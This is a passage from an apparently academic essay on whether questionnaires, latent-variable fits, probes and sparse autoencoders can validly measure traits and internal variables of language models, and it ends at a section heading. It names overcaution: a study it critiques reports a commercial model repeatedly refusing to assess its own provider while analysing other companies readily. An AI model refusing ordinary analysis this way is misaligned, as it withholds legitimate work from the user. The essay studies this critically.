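Psychologists have spent decades testing what personality questionnaires measure, but they tested them on people. To compare a person's score with a model's, a researcher needs *measurement invariance*, which means that the questionnaire measures the same thing in both groups. If $x$ is a set of answers and $\xi$ is the trait, the condition is

$$P(x \mid \xi, \text{person}) = P(x \mid \xi, \text{model}).$$

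A person and a model with the same amount of the trait must have the same probability of giving any particular set of answers. *Metric invariance* is weaker and requires only that each item has the same loading for models as for people.

Invariance can fail when a language model tends to agree with any statement. People who agree that they are talkative usually disagree that they are quiet, so the two items load on extraversion with opposite signs. The model, however, might give both items 5 out of 5. The usual scoring reverses the second answer to 1 and takes the average, which is 3, so the model appears moderately extraverted only because it agreed with both statements.

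Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, tested whether such questionnaires are valid for language models. According to Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, the models' answers did not reproduce the latent structure expected from people. *Position* (2025), which argues for replacing human tests with tests designed for AI, gives an example of a personality test that lacks invariance. It concludes that either such a test is flawed or personality works differently in language models, if they have personalities at all.

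Plisiecki and colleagues then asked what structure the answers do have. They gave 50 language models 45 questionnaires on subjects from personality and anxiety to religion, one item per request, and asked for a single number in reply. They scored each model on each questionnaire, weighting the items according to the main dimension of the models' own answers, then ran a principal component analysis on the 45 scores. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance and the second 12.0%. The first component's share would probably be lower for the individual answers, because the scoring keeps only the main dimension of each questionnaire.

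The questionnaire scores are poor discriminant evidence for the human names. Ignoring signs, scores on an empathy questionnaire correlated with the first component at 0.946, and scores on a questionnaire about the need for definite answers correlated with it at 0.913. The two sets of scores must therefore correlate with each other at 0.73 or more, also ignoring sign. A researcher who reported that one model is more empathic and another more averse to ambiguity would largely be reporting the same difference twice.

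Plisiecki and colleagues call the component the "Pinocchio dimension" because they think it partly reflects how readily a model ascribes experiences to itself. They found that items closer in meaning to bodily symptoms and emotional distress tended to be associated with the component, though wording accounted for only about 7% of the variation between items. They then compared the models' answers under a neutral prompt with their answers under a second prompt, which told them to answer as a typical human would. Under the second prompt, a model can agree with a statement such as "I picture scenes in my mind" without claiming that this is true of itself. The models disagreed much less under this prompt, with variance about 61% lower. A score that gave more weight to the items on which disagreement fell most correlated with the component at 0.864, but some of this correlation arises because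 both scores use the same answers to the neutral prompt.

Human ratings provide a more independent test. Three psychology interns who did not know the hypothesis rated items on six properties, including how far each item concerns a person's inner life and how favourably agreeing with it would portray that person. For 289 items, Plisiecki and colleagues tested which ratings predict how strongly an item goes with the component. With all six ratings in one regression, the coefficient was 0.233 (95% interval 0.054 to 0.413) for inner-life content and −0.406 (−0.653 to −0.159) for social desirability. Models that score high therefore tend to agree more with statements about inner experience, but also with statements that portray them unfavourably. Together, the six ratings explained 22.1% of the variation between items.

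So the component only partly deserves its name, and Plisiecki and colleagues themselves call the interpretation partial. Some individual items don't seem to fit the name. The item that correlates most positively with the component is about rarely changing one's opinion. The ten that correlate most negatively include "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit", which is clearly about experience. The way answers are scored may explain this second mismatch. Seven of those ten items come from the BIS/BAS scales, a questionnaire on sensitivity to threat and reward, whose standard answers run from 1 ("very true") to 4 ("very false"). If the researchers correlated the raw numbers, as their formula suggests, these items have the wrong sign and the study may understate the component's link with experience.

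### Do questionnaires measure stable dispositions?

A defender of questionnaires can reply that even if "empathy" and "need for closure" don't apply to language models, the answers may still reflect some lasting disposition in which models differ, and researchers can give it a better name. Plisiecki and colleagues cite several studies that report stable psychological profiles for language models, but also evidence that scores shift substantially with the wording of the prompt.

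Their own data partly support the reply. Three items appeared twice with identical prompts, and the two answers were the same 70.5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.55. Single answers are therefore noisy, partly because the researchers deliberately left random sampling on. Averages were much steadier. Thirty-five items appeared in two questionnaires with the same answer scale, and the models' averages over the two sets of answers correlated at 0.915. Questionnaires for people also rely on averaging.

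Changing the prompt had a larger effect. In a third condition, Plisiecki and colleagues asked the models to answer as themselves, using whatever in their own functioning corresponds to the human experience in the question. One component again explained the largest share of the variance, 41.3%. But the ranking of models on the score that emphasises the items on which disagreement fell most correlated at only 0.48 with the ranking under the neutral prompt. Perhaps the models were answering different questions under the two prompts, and a model can consistently deny having feelings while consistently reporting something analogous to them. In that case the disposition is real, but its definition has to include the prompt, just as the definition of a model's formality has to include the user.

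The reply's main weakness is its lack of predictive evidence. Plisiecki and colleagues compare questionnaire answers with other questionnaire answers and with ratings of the items. They do not test whether a model that scores high on the component also talks about its feelings when a user asks for help with a spreadsheet. If it did, the name would be much better justified. For now, the evidence supports the claim that models have a fairly stable disposition to answer questionnaires in a certain way. As Plisiecki and colleagues point out, it is not evidence that a model has the experiences it reports.

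The component also describes differences between models, which can be large even within one company. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, while the highest score among the 50 models was 8.05. Plisiecki and colleagues hypothesise that the dimension arises in post-training, when companies train models to be agreeable and not to pass as human. Testing this would require successive versions of a single model, saved during training.

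### A "latent gap" from one conversation

In *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, Lee (2025) estimated a latent variable for every turn of a single 86-turn conversation in Korean between the researcher and a commercial language model. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on people's judgements of a model's replies.) The model readily analysed other companies but often declined to assess its own provider. Lee gave each turn one of three labels: normal performance; "functional refusal", in which the model says it cannot do something it does elsewhere; or "meta-narrative", in which it describes its own role or limits.

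Lee explains the sequence of labels by an "alignment-competence gap", $G_t = A_t - C_t$, where $A_t$ is the pressure on the model to comply with policy at turn $t$ and $C_t$ is its competence. The tendency to refuse is

$$q_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta G_t}}.$$

The probability of a meta-narrative, $m_t$, depends on the size of the gap and on $q_t$. The model refuses with probability $(1-m_t)\,q_t$ and performs normally with probability $(1-m_t)(1-q_t)$. For example, if $\beta G_t = 1$, then $q_t$ is 0.73. With $m_t = 0.5$, the model refuses with probability 0.37 and performs normally with probability 0.13.

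The fit has to find 86 gaps and several shared parameters from 86 labels. With so much freedom, one could choose each gap to suit its own label, so Lee also penalises changes from one turn to the next. In simplified form, the fit minimises

$$-\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid G_t) + \lambda \sum_t (G_t - G_{t-1})^2,$$

where $y_t$ is the label and $\lambda$ sets how smooth the curve must be. Lee chose $\lambda \approx 1.15$ because the average probability of a meta-narrative, over the turns with that label, was then about 0.5. The paper openly calls this choice interpretive and claims no predictive validity. But it goes on to treat the probabilities near 0.5 as a sign that meta-narratives arise in an uncertain zone between normal performance and refusal. Lee had chosen the smoothing to produce those values, so they cannot count as a finding.

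The sign of the gap has a similar problem. Lee reports that the gap starts negative and later turns positive, and interprets the negative start as competence exceeding pressure. But the published code adds a penalty of 100 times the square of the average gap, which keeps the average close to zero. Any curve that rises over the conversation must then start below zero and end above it. The code also fits only the difference between pressure and competence. Adding 10 to both at every turn would leave every probability unchanged, so the data cannot determine the level of either.

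Lee first calls pressure and competence "interpretive coordinates" and does not claim that they are latent states or modules of the model. Lee later associates meta-narratives with "accumulated internal pressure" and says they absorb the excess. This wording claims much more than the fit supports, since the fit uses nothing from inside the network. The absorbing effect comes from the formula, which assigns meta-narratives their probability first and divides the rest between the other two labels. When $m_t$ rises fast enough, refusals must become less likely. MacCorquodale and Meehl objected to the same kind of shift, from describing behaviour to claiming an internal mechanism, in Freud's account of the libido.

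Even without the word "internal", the name "accumulated pressure" needs evidence that the conversation doesn't provide. Questions about the provider became more common as the conversation went on, so the labels may follow the topic of each question, with nothing building up. A researcher could test this by asking the same question at the start of many new conversations and late in many long ones, then comparing how often the model refuses. So far, the gap is a smoothed curve through one person's labels. That is a reasonable way to draw the course of a conversation, but no convergent, discriminant or predictive evidence supports either "pressure" or "competence".

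### One valid score, two mechanisms

Suppose two chatbots each refuse the same 120 of 300 borderline requests, and a researcher calls this share, 40%, their caution score. Across many chatbots, the score agrees closely with refusal rates on other sets of requests and is unrelated to reply length or general ability. It also predicts how often each chatbot refuses the following month. The researcher can then fairly call it a valid measure of how readily a chatbot refuses.

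In the first chatbot, the language model writes the refusals itself. In the second, a separate program screens each request, and if it classifies the request as risky, it returns a fixed refusal without passing the request to the language model. The score is equally valid for both, but searching the second model's activations would not reveal the cause of those 120 refusals. Someone choosing between the chatbots may not care about this difference, but an engineer who wants to reduce unnecessary refusals has to know about it.

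The same uncertainty affects the conversation that Lee analysed. Lee finds it unlikely that a keyword filter explains the refusals, partly because paraphrased questions led to similar refusals. But a filter that classifies requests by meaning would catch paraphrases too.

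## Can behaviour alone single out an internal variable?

The two chatbots in the last example refused the same 120 of 300 requests, but they might respond differently to the next one. To find the limits of behavioural evidence, suppose a researcher has complete knowledge at the interaction level, meaning the probability that a network gives to every token after every possible text. If this leaves some fact about the network's internals open, further prompting cannot settle it.

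Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, give the standard formal definition of identifiability. Let $\theta$ be a complete description of a model, internals included, and let $p_\theta$ be the probabilities it produces. The model is identifiable up to an equivalence relation $\sim$ if

$$p_\theta = p_{\theta'} \implies \theta \sim \theta'.$$

The relation $\sim$ specifies which differences between descriptions behaviour leaves undetermined. If $\theta \sim \theta'$ means that the two descriptions are equal, behaviour determines the whole description. If it means that they are equal apart from the order of their latent variables, behaviour determines everything except that order. A single quantity $q$ is identifiable if $p_\theta = p_{\theta'}$ implies $q(\theta) = q(\theta')$. In Lee's model of refusals, for example, the levels of pressure and competence are not identifiable.

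Whether two systems count as equivalent depends on what researchers can do to them. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look the same and weigh the same, but respond differently to a magnet. At the interaction level, researchers have only prompts and outputs, which may not determine which coordinates describe the latent variables, how the network computes its outputs, or whether the variables belong to the network or to its training text.

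### Two sets of factors for the same replies

Suppose that formality raises the use of full forms and the length of sentences, while politeness raises the number of thanks and apologies. In the linear factor model $x = Lf + e$, let the two factors be uncorrelated with variance 1, and let the loadings be

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0\\0.6&0\\0&0.6\\0&0.8\end{pmatrix}, \qquad R=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad LR\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.57&-0.57\\0.42&-0.42\\0.42&0.42\\0.57&0.57\end{pmatrix}.$$

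$R$ is a rotation by 45 degrees. The rotated factors are $f'_1 = (f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$, which might be called carefulness, and $f'_2 = (f_2-f_1)/\sqrt2$, which is high for polite but informal replies and might be called friendliness. Since $RR^\top$ is the identity matrix, $(LR)(LR)^\top = LL^\top$, and the two sets of factors imply the same correlations. For example, full forms and sentence length correlate at $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$ in the original version and at $0.57 \times 0.42 + 0.57 \times 0.42 \approx 0.48$ in the rotated one. A researcher could therefore report either formality and politeness or carefulness and friendliness, and fit the correlations equally well. Preferring $L$ for its zeros, as most people would, assumes that each feature depends on few factors.

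Smolin and Wilder's degree of belief avoids this problem, because a single number cannot be rotated and the stated probabilities fix its scale. With two or more factors, *independent component analysis* (ICA), which looks for factors that are fully independent rather than merely uncorrelated, can sometimes help. Suppose formality and politeness are independent and each is spread evenly over a range. Their values fill a square when plotted against each other. After the rotation the square stands on a corner, so a reply with the highest possible carefulness must have zero friendliness. The rotated factors are therefore dependent, so ICA can reject them and recover the original factors up to order, sign and scale. If both factors follow normal distributions, however, the cloud of points is round and looks the same after any rotation, so ICA cannot identify the original factors.

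Assuming that the factors are independent no longer helps to single them out once the features may depend on them through any smooth function. For example, one can treat the values of two independent standard normal factors as a point in the plane and rotate it about the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin. The distance stays the same and every direction remains equally likely, so the result is again two independent standard normal factors, but each is now a nonlinear mixture of the original two. A nonlinear model that reverses the rotation before producing the features fits exactly as well as the original. The same construction works for factors with other smooth distributions, because one can convert each to a standard normal distribution, apply the rotation and convert back.

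Joshi and colleagues cite Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) and Locatello and colleagues (2019) for the result that nobody can recover latent variables from unlabelled data without additional structure. They also show that a good fit does little to identify these variables. An autoencoder compresses data into a few latent numbers and reconstructs the data from them. Inserting any invertible function after the compression and its inverse before the reconstruction changes the latent numbers but not the reconstruction error.

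### Two networks with the same outputs

Even if everyone agreed on the coordinates, the same outputs could come from different computations. Let $h$ be the activations at some layer, and suppose that the next step multiplies them by a matrix of weights, $W$. Choose any invertible matrix $A$, change the earlier weights so that the layer produces $h' = Ah$, and replace $W$ with $W' = WA^{-1}$. Then

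$$W'h' = WA^{-1}Ah = Wh,$$

and everything after this step is unchanged. With two activations, for example,

$$h=\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad W=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad h'=\begin{pmatrix}4\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad W'=\begin{pmatrix}2&-3\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both versions pass on the values 5 and 4. Suppose the first activation in the original network, here 3, is its formality value. In the altered network, the first activation is 4 and mixes formality with something else. The two networks give the same output for every prompt, so behaviour cannot show that a particular unit or direction carries formality.

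The altered network still has its formality variable, which is now $h'_1 - h'_2$. In general, if $z = g(h)$ in the original network, then $z = g(A^{-1}h')$ in the altered one. This kind of ambiguity undermines claims about where a variable is, but not the claim that the network has one.

A difference in how the network organises its computation is more serious. Suppose that one network adds up a patient's risk points, $r = a + 2b$, where $a$ comes from age and $b$ from blood pressure. It recommends screening if $r$ exceeds 3 and accepts a bet that the patient has the disease if $r$ exceeds 5. A second network does the same addition separately for each decision, so it has no common risk variable that both decisions use. The two networks give identical answers about every patient, so Smolin and Wilder's method would assign them the same degrees of belief. But raising $r$ inside the first network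 could change both answers, while raising one of the totals in the second could change only one.

### Causes of the text and variables of the network

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and their moods, beliefs and purposes influenced their words. A latent variable that accounts for the text may describe these causes rather than anything in the network. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that researchers often conflate. A representation is *statistically* identifiable if training the model again yields the same representation, up to some simple transformation. It is *structurally* identifiable if it matches the latent causes of the data. Training could produce the same representation every time even if that representation matched none of the causes.

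In-context learning is a good example. A language model that reads a few film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" can often label the next review correctly, with no change to its weights. Xie and colleagues (2021) explained this ability as implicit Bayesian inference. In their account, a hidden concept $c$ influences each training document, and a model that predicts such documents well must predict as if it inferred the concept behind the prompt:

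$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c p(y \mid c, \text{prompt})\, p(c \mid \text{prompt}).$$

The equation describes the predictions. Claiming that the network computes $p(c \mid \text{prompt})$ somewhere and uses it requires further evidence, as a classical example from probability shows. Suppose that each document is a string of heads and tails from a coin with its own hidden bias, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, the probability of another head is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. Now suppose instead that each document comes from its own urn, which starts with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails". The writer draws a ball, records it, and puts it back with another of the same kind. After $k$ heads in $n$ draws, $k+1$ of the $n+2$ balls are marked "heads". The coins and the urns produce every document with the same probability, but only the coins have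 a hidden bias. A network that merely counts heads would therefore match the predictions of an ideal Bayesian who infers the bias.

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, later tested whether a network represents the latent causes of its training text, in a setting where they knew those causes. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on short programs that move a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. Each training example gave the grid before the program ran, the grid afterwards, and the program's six to ten commands, but not the grids in between.

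Jin and Rinard point out that a text may not determine such hidden states. In one example, the command to put down a marker might instead make the robot jump to a random square, and the next command, a right turn, make it jump back, put down the marker and then turn. The final grid is the same as with the usual meanings, but the grid after the first command is different. A larger set of programs can rule out some of these alternatives, and they call the states that remain undetermined "free".

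They then trained probes to predict the hidden grids from the network's activations. To check that the probes were not computing the grids entirely by themselves, they also trained probes to predict the hidden states of an alternative version of the language, chosen to be no harder to learn. They conclude from the comparison that the network had learned to represent the real states. So a network can come to represent the causes of its training text, but Jin and Rinard had to examine its activations to find this out. Their result doesn't establish the full Bayesian account, and the failures of updating in *From Prompts to Posteriors* show that good text prediction doesn't guarantee sound Bayesian answers.

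### Assumptions that narrow the alternatives

Researchers in *causal representation learning* look for assumptions under which latent variables become identifiable. They usually assume that latent variables $c$ produce the observations $x$ through an unknown function, $x = m(c)$. A theorem's implications depend on what $x$ is. If $x$ is a list of features of replies, even perfect recovery of $c$ yields only behavioural latent variables. If $x$ is a layer's activations, $c$ describes how those activations vary, and researchers must still show that later computation uses $c$.

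Labels can rule out the 45-degree rotation. Suppose every reply is labelled "job application" or "chat", and the two factors are independent within each label. Both factors have variance 1, except that formality has variance 4 among job applications. The rotated factors then have covariance $(1-4)/2 = -1.5$ among job applications, while the original factors remain uncorrelated. Only the original factors, up to order, sign and scale, are uncorrelated under both labels. For nonlinear models, Joshi and colleagues cite results that use changes in the distribution of the data over time. At best, such results recover the variables up to their order and an invertible transformation of each one. A researcher can check whether the features of replies vary differently under different labels, but it is hard to check whether the latent factors are independent within each label without knowing the factors.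 That independence seems doubtful for formality and politeness, which probably rise together in job applications too.

Interventions on the latent variables can reveal more than observation. If formality normally makes writers more polite, the two variables are correlated, and observation alone may not show which affects which. Setting formality directly would change politeness, but setting politeness would not change formality. Identifiability theorems show that enough different interventions determine the latent variables, typically up to order and scale, and the causal relations between them. With a chatbot, however, a researcher can change only the prompt. The instruction "be formal" may also make the model more polite, more cautious and more verbose. A researcher can check that it raises formality ratings, but checking that it directly affects nothing else would require already knowing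 the other latent variables and how to measure them.

A less demanding method uses pairs of samples that differ in only a few latent variables. If two replies differ only in formality, the change in $(f_1, f_2)$ is, say, $(1, 0)$. In the rotated coordinates the same change is about $(0.71, -0.71)$, so both coordinates change. Selecting the coordinates that change least often therefore gives formality and politeness, provided that some pairs differ only in formality and others only in politeness. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which apply this idea to a model's activations and recover the variables that changed, up to order and scale. Researchers do not need to know which variables changed in which pair.

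The same arithmetic shows how the method can fail. If every pair changes formality and politeness together, by $(1, 1)$, the rotated coordinates change by $(1.41, 0)$, and the method will select "carefulness". Joshi and colleagues warn of this problem for sentiment and topic. This assumption is easier to satisfy than most, because researchers can write pairs that separate the concepts they care about. But they cannot be sure that an edit changes only what they intended. For example, replacing "can't" with "cannot" makes a sentence more formal, but may also make it more emphatic.

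Another approach assumes that the latent variables form a hierarchy. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat a written chain of reasoning as the result of discrete hidden choices. Some choices select an operation, such as substitution, and others select the intermediate result to apply it to. They prove that the hidden choices and the connections between them are identifiable from the distribution of reasoning texts, up to a relabelling of the options within each choice. One condition is that different choices leave different traces. When solving $2(x+3)=14$, for example, a next line of $x+3=7$ shows that the writer divided first, and $2x+6=14$ that they expanded the bracket. Another condition is that the context leaves few plausible options for each choice.

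Kong and colleagues also show that demonstrations covering only some of the valid solutions cannot identify the full distribution of solutions. Suppose the demonstrations include only solutions that make up 60% of the distribution for each problem. The full distribution and one that generates only those solutions, with their probabilities scaled up to total 100%, would produce identical demonstrations. Yet the probabilities in the two distributions differ by a total of $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$, out of a possible 2. The demonstrations therefore cannot reveal a hidden choice that is visible only in the missing solutions. Kong and colleagues ran their controlled experiments on artificial string-transformation tasks whose operations they had defined themselves. For an ordinary language model, nobody has an independent list of the hidden choices to check the conditions against. The theorem also identifies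 the choices behind the reasoning text without showing that the network makes them.

*Beyond the Black Box* covers hierarchies of continuous variables, with image generation as its main application. It recovers each variable separately, up to order and an invertible transformation. This relies partly on assuming that each concept depends on few others, which the paper justifies by the principle that the simplest causal model that explains the data is the true one. The principle is a reasonable way to choose between models that fit the data equally well, but because they fit equally well, the fit cannot confirm that the choice is correct.

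### What identical predictions determine

The last layer of a language model is the best case for behavioural evidence. Let $h(x)$ be the last layer's activations after text $x$, and let $w_y$ be the list of weights for token $y$. The network calculates a score $h(x)^\top w_y$ for each token and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\!\big(h(x)^\top w_y\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\!\big(h(x)^\top w_{y'}\big)}.$$

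For any token $y$ and a fixed comparison token $y_0$, it follows that

$$\ln \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = h(x)^\top (w_y - w_{y_0}).$$

The left-hand side is behaviour. If the layer has $d$ activations, $d$ suitable tokens give $d$ linear equations, which determine $h(x)$ once the weights are known. A second network with the same probabilities must satisfy the same equations with its own weights. Hence $h(x) = Ah'(x)$, with one invertible matrix $A$ for all texts. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves a theorem of this kind for a large family of models. The two networks must have the same vocabulary and last-layer size, but their other layers can be completely different. So the only ambiguity left at the last layer is the one in the $h' = Ah$ example.

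Behaviour can therefore establish some facts about a network's internals. Marconato and colleagues prove that the difference between the weights for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest" exactly when the two log-ratios of probabilities are proportional in every context. A researcher could in principle check this proportionality from outputs alone. They also prove that certain linear properties hold in all networks with the same predictions or in none. One example is whether a linear probe on the last layer can predict how the model would answer "Is the text written in English?". This sort of yes-or-no classification doesn't require knowing the matrix $A$, but Joshi and colleagues suggest that editing a single piece of knowledge would require identifying individual variables.

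The theorem requires *diversity*, which means that the activations and the differences between token weights point in enough directions to span the whole space. This can be checked in an open model. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, expect GPT-2 to meet the condition easily, because it has about 50,000 tokens and the size of its last layer is on the order of thousands. Marconato and colleagues extend the result to networks that lack diversity or have last layers of different sizes. In those cases, the matrix relates only the parts of the activations that affect the probabilities, and the other parts can differ in any way. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that the directions researchers add to activations to steer a model are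 similarly ambiguous.

A greater difficulty is that two separately trained networks never make exactly the same predictions, and similar predictions do not guarantee similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues measure how similar predictions are with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of two models' probabilities, which is zero if they are identical. Training a model to predict text amounts to reducing its KL divergence from the distribution of the text. In a simple example, a network's last layer has two activations, so each token's weights can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. The activations for each text cluster near the arrow of its most likely next token. Nielsen and colleagues build a second network by shuffling the arrows and moving each cluster along with its arrow. They then lengthen all the arrows in both networks. The probability of the most likely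 token approaches 1 in both, so the divergence between them approaches zero. But for some ways of shuffling, no linear map turns one arrangement of clusters into the other. In practice, too, some image classifiers that Nielsen and colleagues trained performed about equally well but had substantially different representations.

In a follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) prove that similar scores, as opposed to similar probabilities, do guarantee similar last layers up to a linear map. A small KL divergence guarantees similar scores only if no token ever has a probability below some limit $\tau$, and even then only through the bound

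$$d_{\text{score}}^2 \le \frac{4(\ln \tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\text{KL}}.$$

With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. The divergence would have to be extremely small for the bound to be useful. The problem also appeared in small "student" models trained to imitate a larger "teacher" on images. Students trained on the KL divergence could match the teacher's predictions while losing concepts that a linear probe could find in the teacher. Students trained to match the teacher's scores preserved these concepts better.

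Large language models may do better than the worst case these results describe. Roeder and colleagues found that representations came closer to being equal up to a linear map as they increased model capacity and the amount of data. In synthetic experiments by Nielsen and colleagues (2025), wider networks also had more similar representations. This suggests that a linear property found in one large model may well appear in another, but the similarity is an observed tendency, and the KL divergence alone cannot guarantee it.

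Most internal variables that interest researchers are in earlier layers, where later nonlinear steps transform the activations before they affect the output. Nelson and colleagues prove a weaker result for these layers. If two training runs end with the same outputs, the activations at an intermediate layer agree up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most

$$\varepsilon = c_D \sqrt{2L + L^2}\; \Delta.$$

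Here $c_D$ and $\Delta$ are constants that do not depend on the model, and $L$ (a number, not the loading matrix) bounds how much the later layers distort small distances. If they stretch or shrink them by a factor of at most 1.01, then $L = 0.01$ and the square root is 0.14. At a factor of 2, it is 1.73. If the activations have suitable independent components, ICA can then determine the remaining rotation up to order and sign. The result depends on the later layers preserving distances well, which Nelson and colleagues acknowledge is difficult to test, although many common training techniques encourage it. It also requires full optimisation on unlimited data. Since the result concerns the layer as a whole, a researcher would still have to find which function of the activations, if any, is formality.

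## What does finding a variable in the activations show?

The most common way to look for such a function is to train a *probe*, a small model that predicts a property from activations. For formality, a researcher collects texts that people have labelled formal or informal and runs the network on each of them, leaving its weights unchanged. The researcher records the activations $h$ at a chosen layer and token, then fits

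$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{formal} \mid h) = w^\top h + b$$

on most of the texts. Here $w$ contains one weight per activation, and the fit adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the labels as probable as possible. The remaining texts show how often the probe is right about activations that played no part in the fit.

High accuracy shows that one can *decode* formality from the activations, meaning that a weighted sum of them can predict the label. It doesn't show that the network uses this information, because training the probe doesn't involve anything the network computes after $h$. Suppose the next layer uses only the first of two activations, while formality affects only the second. The probe will put its weight on the second and may predict formality with 95% accuracy, even though that activation has no effect on the output. Similarly, the decoder's success in locating gpt-oss-20b in its maze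 does not show that the model used that position to choose its moves.

Accuracy doesn't settle which property the probe has found either. Suppose a network keeps formality in one activation and politeness in another. Both average 0 in chat messages and 2 in job applications, and within each group they vary independently and normally with a standard deviation of 1. A researcher labels the applications "formal" and the same number of chats "informal". The most accurate probe is then

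$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{formal} \mid h) = 2h_1 + 2h_2 - 4,$$

which is right 92% of the time. A probe that reads the formality activation alone is right only 84% of the time. The more accurate probe has found the mixture called "carefulness" in the rotation example, and it gives a polite but informal message, with $h = (0, 2)$, a probability of one half. The researcher would notice the mistake only by testing the probe on such messages.

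### Probes on an untrained network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the photographs' emotional content, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, an early language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers, so that the network has learned nothing.

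The test used 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. For each sentence, the researchers averaged the activations over its tokens. At several layers, principal components of these averages correlated with sentiment at the usual 5% significance level, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. The correlations are weak evidence because about five in every hundred such tests would reach that level by chance, and the researchers expect a standard correction to remove them.

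The probe's success needs another explanation, and the arithmetic of averaging suggests one. A random network still gives each word $v$ its own vector $e_v$. If $c_v$ is the share of the sentence's tokens that are $v$, the average at the first layer is roughly $\sum_v c_v e_v$, and the probe computes

$$w^\top \sum_v c_v e_v = \sum_v c_v\,(w^\top e_v).$$

This is a weighted word count. The random layers scramble the information about which words appear but don't destroy it, so the probe can learn a positive weight for "wonderful" and a negative one for "awful". The probe therefore does the sentiment analysis itself, using word information that the network only passes on.

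A better baseline than guessing is therefore the same probe trained on random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a significance test. If $T$ is the probe's accuracy on the trained network and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are its accuracies on $B$ random versions, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}.$$

With 100 random networks, $p$ falls below 0.05 only if at most four of them match the trained one.

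For sentiment, now with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The third experiment used a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of named places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small open model. The random versions kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and by the last layer the difference was far larger than chance would produce. So Pythia's layers add some geographic information, but much of what a probe finds in them is already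 in the word vectors.

The sentiment result is weaker than it may sound, because the trained network's advantage over the random ones grew in the later layers and might be significant in a larger sample. A failed comparison also does not show that the network ignores the property, since a trained network may well use information that was already present in its input. The comparison measures how much easier training has made it to decode the property, and a network that passes might still not use it.

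The choice of baseline depends on the claim. Randomising every weight tests whether training matters, and randomising all but the word vectors tests whether training the later layers matters. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe memorises, and Jin and Rinard's alternative robot language tested whether the probe computes the answer itself. Rotating the activations at random is useful for claims about single units, but not for claims based on linear probes, which can undo any rotation. If a unit tracks formality no better than the units of a rotated copy do, that unit is not special in tracking formality.

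### How a sparse autoencoder divides up activations

A researcher who trains a probe has to decide in advance what to look for. Sparse autoencoders need no labels. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the general form:

$$u = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,u + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first step, the encoder, converts the activations $h$ into the values $u$ of the SAE's units, which usually far outnumber the activations. The function $\sigma$ sets most of these values to zero. The second step, the decoder, rebuilds the activations as a sum of directions, one for each active unit. Training minimises

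$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i |u_i|,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises large or numerous unit values. A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest values.

Suppose an SAE has the four directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(0.8,0.6)$, and must reconstruct $h = (7,7)$. It can use 7 of the first and 7 of the second, or 5 of the third and 5 of the fourth. Both reconstructions are exact and use two directions. An L1 penalty favours the third and fourth directions, since 5 + 5 is less than 7 + 7, while the objective of a TopK SAE with $k = 2$ scores both reconstructions equally. Neither the reconstruction error nor the sparsity constraint depends on what the network does with $h$ afterwards. An SAE therefore finds a sparse description of the activations, and concluding that the network computes with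 the same directions requires a further assumption.

### Different seeds, different units

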